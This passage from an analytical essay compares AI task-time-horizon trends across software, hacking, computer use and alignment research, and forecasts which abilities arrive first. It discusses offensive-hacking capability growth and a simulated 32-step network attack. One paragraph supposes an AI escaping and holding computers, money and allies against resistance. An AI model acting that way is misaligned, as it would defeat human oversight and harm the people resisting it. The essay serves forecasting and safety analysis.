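h ÷ t = 2^2.31 ≈ 5

A model's 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of its 50% horizon. The curve puts its 99% horizon at about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. Epoch AI used a slightly steeper curve and got about 1/100. On either figure, a model with a ten-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person a few minutes. Both figures are long extrapolations. METR says measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

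The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main comparison if *b* is below 0.25 for most models. It found that a video's length hardly affects how well models answer questions about it, and that OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive freelance programming jobs as on cheap ones.

### How far apart domains can be

In the 2025 comparison, the best models had horizons of 50 minutes to a few hours in programming, competition mathematics and science questions. These horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by clicking and typing were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software was improving more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months.

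If two domains have the same doubling time *d*, and the horizon in one is *k* times shorter, the weaker domain is behind by:

lag = d × log₂ k

For a horizon 50 times shorter and a doubling time of four months:

4 × log₂ 50 ≈ 23 months

This is close to METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. The lag depends much more on the doubling time than on the size of the gap. With a four-month doubling time, a gap of 40 to 100 times means a lag of 21 to 27 months. With a gap of 50 times, doubling times of two to six months mean a lag of 11 to 34 months.

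If the horizon in the weaker domain also grows more slowly, that domain falls further behind. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates horizons for models that have to answer without writing out their reasoning. The doubling time was 246 days in mathematics and science but 387 days in language and reasoning. At those rates, the first horizon would grow almost eightfold in two years and the second less than fourfold.

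That is what we would expect if AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check. But the estimates are very noisy, and a model that answers without writing out its reasoning is very different from an agent that works on a project for days. The 2025 comparison can't settle the question either, because nearly all its benchmarks were easy to score and therefore easy to train on. METR had so few domains with short horizons that it couldn't tell whether such domains usually catch up.

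### Software and hacking

Software has the longest series of estimates. In January 2026, METR re-estimated its horizons with a larger set of tasks and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. The estimated horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time was about 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

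Estimates for later models are much less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). That interval covers nearly four doublings, or about 15 months of progress if each doubling takes four months. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

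For hacking, AISI uses 80% horizons and limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend predicted. AISI also fitted a trend to METR's software results at the same success rate and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, so models were not clearly improving faster at hacking than at software engineering.

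Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested models on 291 hacking tasks with help from ten security professionals. Clark quotes the study's main results in *Import AI 452*. The 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months from 2019, and every 5.7 months from 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 3.2 hours.

Those two horizons assume a budget of two million tokens. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex reached 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The larger budget therefore lengthened the horizon as much as ten months of progress would, with horizons doubling every 5.7 months.

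This makes it hard to say whether AI hacking ability lags behind software ability. Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours on METR's software tasks and 3.2 hours on Lyptus's hacking tasks, an apparent lag of nine to eleven months. Most of that lag could come from different token budgets. METR gives models enough tokens for their performance to level off, whereas GPT-5.3 Codex's hacking horizon more than tripled when it was given a larger budget.

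Changing the tasks can matter as much. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, found a hacking horizon of only six minutes for the best models of mid-2025, doubling about every five months. A direct comparison with Lyptus's 3.2 hours would imply that the horizon grew 32-fold in the ten months between the two models' releases, or doubled every two months, which is much faster than either study found. Peters based many of his time estimates on how quickly the first team in a hacking competition solved a problem. This makes hard tasks look short, and he agreed that it could explain much of the low result.

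| Series | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software | 50% | since 2019 | 6.5 months |
| METR, software | 50% | since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| METR, software | 50% | since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| AISI's fit to METR's software results | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| AISI, hacking | 80% | late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, hacking | 50% | since 2019 | 9.8 months |
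| Lyptus, hacking | 50% | since 2024 | 5.7 months |

Alignment and capabilities experiments both depend heavily on software engineering. The table gives no reason to expect AI's engineering ability to fall far behind its hacking ability or get far ahead of it.

### Research inside AI companies

Benchmark tasks are tidier than real research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates how much this matters, using OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. He puts the 80% horizon on those tasks at about 15 minutes for January to July 2026, compared with about three hours for Mythos Preview on METR's benchmark. Even on OpenAI tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86% of the time.

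Part of this gap comes from how the two sets of tasks are timed. METR times contractors who are new to a task, while OpenAI's researchers already know their own code. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam mentions an estimate that someone who knows the work can be up to ten times as fast. If so, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 15 minutes might take a newcomer two and a half hours, and the gap would nearly disappear.

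Naam says even a tenfold difference isn't enough to explain the gap. In the same November essay, he uses newer data to put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for impossible tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. The horizons he would expect from newer models' scores on general capability tests are 33 and 41 times as long, so a tenfold correction would still leave a gap of three or four times. But these longer horizons are extrapolations, because METR's tasks were too short to measure such models well.

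The slow growth is more surprising than the low level. The horizon grew between June and October, but far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Naam found that July's results were similar to the average for the whole period, although OpenAI says that success rates generally rose. Growth may be slow because researchers give better models harder work. A task that takes a person 15 minutes can be routine or need a good deal of judgment, and researchers who trust a model more will probably give it more tasks that need judgment. The horizon could then stay flat while the model improves.

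AI can speed up capabilities research without a long task horizon, so these figures don't show that such a speedup is still far off. Naam notes that Anthropic's figures from September include no research tasks that AI completed autonomously, but also reports that METR thinks AI-assisted research probably caused most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. AI can save a researcher a lot of time by doing many short tasks, even if an agent left alone for a week would achieve little. A long horizon matters more for research that runs without people.

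METR has also tried measuring research in money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and each further 1% reduction now cost around $2,500, mostly in labour. The AI models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while two older models produced no real speedup.

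Claude agents did far better on the weak-to-strong problem, where they went well past the human baseline with about $18,000 of work. Both problems had a clear score, but two people had spent a week on the weak-to-strong problem, while a community of volunteers had been optimising the other for nearly two years. Agents may therefore contribute more to neglected alignment problems than to capabilities problems that many engineers have already worked on. This would favour alignment research for a while, though the advantage would shrink as the easy improvements ran out.

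### How far away each threshold is

Knowing which horizon is longer isn't enough to tell which ability will arrive first, because the thresholds may differ too. If an ability requires tasks of length *H*, the time until AI reaches it is:

time = d × log₂(H ÷ h)

The table applies this to an AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours (METR's estimate for Opus 4.6) and a doubling time of four months. A working week is 40 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours.

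| Length of task | Months until 50% success | Months until 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 3 | 12 |
| One week | 7 | 16 |
| One month | 15 | 24 |
| Six months | 26 | 35 |
| One year | 30 | 39 |

If a serious attack takes a skilled person 20 hours and a useful alignment project takes a month, an AI that is equally good in both domains and improving equally fast will be capable of the attack a year before the project. For both to become possible at the same time, the AI's horizon in alignment research would have to be more than eight times its horizon in attacks.

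The one-year row is relevant to the proposal to begin a chain of successors with agents that can do year-long research projects. At four months per doubling, AI would reach that point about two and a half years after Opus 4.6. With METR's three estimates of the doubling time, the wait would range from 21 to 48 months. These forecasts also extend the trend to tasks more than a hundred times as long as those METR has been able to measure reliably.

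The thresholds are debatable. Some alignment research consists of many short experiments, as it did when agents had half an hour to train each model. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because they can be split among many people or agents. The threshold for this kind of research could therefore be quite low. An AI that escaped and had to keep computers, money and allies against organised resistance would need to follow a plan for much longer. With those two thresholds, the ability to do alignment research would come first.

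Research projects also need several skills, and the one AI acquires last may determine when it can do a whole project. Suppose an AI can write a year's worth of code but can judge research directions only as well as a person who has thought about them for an hour. Its software horizon would then be a poor guide to when it could run the project alone. METR likewise expects the automation of AI research to depend on the last skills that AI acquires.

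Success rates matter as much as task lengths. An attacker may accept a tool that works one time in ten, since ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. With *b* at 0.6, a model has a 10% chance of success on tasks almost 13 times as long as its 50% horizon. For a safety assessment that nobody can check, people might want 99% reliability, which the model has only on tasks 1/200 as long as that horizon. The gap between these two task lengths is about 11 doublings, or nearly four years if the horizon doubles every four months.

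These numbers are illustrative, because the curve is least reliable at its ends and failed attacks may alert defenders. Alignment research can also tolerate failures if people can recognise a success. Chen and colleagues' agents made roughly 150 attempts at each problem, and it didn't matter that most were poor. People need high reliability mainly where they can't tell good results from bad, as with fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. This is one way to quantify the view that alignment research ability comes too late.

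For misuse, the relevant date is when attackers can use a model, which may be some time after its developer builds it. In Lyptus's study, models that anyone can download lagged the best closed ones by about 5.7 months. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, performed about as well on a set of short hacking tasks as the best models from four months earlier. The lag can be larger on long tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, another downloadable model, completed a 32-step simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A few months of delay gives defenders time to fix flaws, but it is short compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts.

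### Testing the method on a known case

Hacking offers a chance to check these calculations against something that has already happened. In February 2026 the best models had a horizon of about 3.2 hours on Lyptus's tasks, with a doubling time of 5.7 months. A person would need about 20 hours for AISI's 32-step attack. The formula predicts that AI should reach a 50% chance of completing it after:

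5.7 × log₂(20 ÷ 3.2) ≈ 15 months

If we start from the 10.5 hours that GPT-5.3 Codex reached with a larger budget, the wait falls to:

5.7 × log₂(20 ÷ 10.5) ≈ 5 months

Mythos Preview completed the attack about two months later, but in only 3 of 10 attempts. The formula predicts when success reaches 50%, so the miss may be smaller than it looks. With *b* at 0.6, a model with a 10.5-hour horizon should complete a 20-hour task about 36% of the time, and one with a 3.2-hour horizon about 17% of the time. Three successes in ten would not be very surprising at either rate.

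By May, AISI had reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, so AI probably reached 50% sooner than either forecast. But AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on this attack, ten times the larger of Lyptus's two budgets. The attack was a single long exercise on an undefended network, while Lyptus used hundreds of separate problems. The slope of 0.6 also comes from software. We can't tell how much of the forecasts' error came from faster progress and how much from these differences.

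A forecast made in February could therefore have been wrong by a year, even though it covered less than three doublings in a domain where researchers can easily score success. Forecasts of when AI will be able to complete a month-long research project cover more doublings and rely on worse data.

### Why horizons can't settle the order

There are very few long tasks to test models on. METR's larger set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them. AISI has six tasks that long. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit, so they can't show where its ability ends. Adding long tasks is expensive because it means paying skilled people to spend days on each one.

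Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty, although the lag formula assumes it does. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both increases are tenfold.

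This could explain part of the apparent acceleration since 2024, because models were passing through the easy stretch at about that time. It could also make a lag look longer than it is. In 2025 the horizon for computer use was around two minutes, but if computer-use tasks follow the same pattern, AI could have caught up in less than the 23 months calculated earlier. Nobody knows whether alignment research has such a stretch, or how long it would be.

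Critics also doubt that METR's tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that they involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource and rarely punish mistakes. He concludes that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That is too strong, since a model that can do a 12-hour programming task is clearly more useful than one that can only do a one-hour task. But his objection to the tasks applies to hazardous abilities as well as research, so horizons could overstate AI's ability in both. In a cyberattack, for example, people defending the network react to the intruder, and one mistake can end the attack.

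In less tidy domains, task length may predict success too weakly for a horizon to mean much. Clark describes a study in which MIT researchers collected 17,000 ratings from workers of how well AI did tasks from their own jobs. By late 2025, AI succeeded on about 70% of one-hour tasks and 50% of one-week tasks. If a week is 40 working hours, the slope is:

b = ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ÷ log₂ 40 ≈ 0.16

This slope is below METR's cut-off of 0.25. At a slope this shallow, raising every success rate near 50% by five percentage points would make the horizon 2.4 times as long, compared with 1.3 times at a slope of 0.6. The workers were also judging whether the result was minimally good enough, which is a lower standard than most research has to meet.

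Unreliable judges can flatten the slope too. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of short research tasks and 10% of long ones, but reviewers get a quarter of their verdicts wrong at random. The measured rates would be 70% and 30%, and a true slope of 0.6 would look like 0.23. Random mistakes like these don't move the 50% point. But if reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, the measured horizon will be too long, and training against their verdicts could lengthen it without improving the research.

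These difficulties may explain why there seems to be no published time horizon for conceptual alignment research. To calculate one, researchers would need problems of different lengths, people who had solved them, and agreement about what counts as a solution. It's unclear how long a problem takes if most people never solve it and one person solves it in an afternoon. Problems with known answers would help, but an AI may have seen the answers in training.

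METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), comes closest, and covers longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the results. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgment than on coding, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of them useful.

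Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to hold back automated alignment research, so this result is more relevant to alignment than anything in the software series. But it tests only one kind of work, judged by one organisation's standards, and even the evaluations that people propose may rarely be useful. The scores are also all zero, so no one can calculate a doubling time from them. They would be the same whether AI was one model generation or many years away from designing a useful evaluation.
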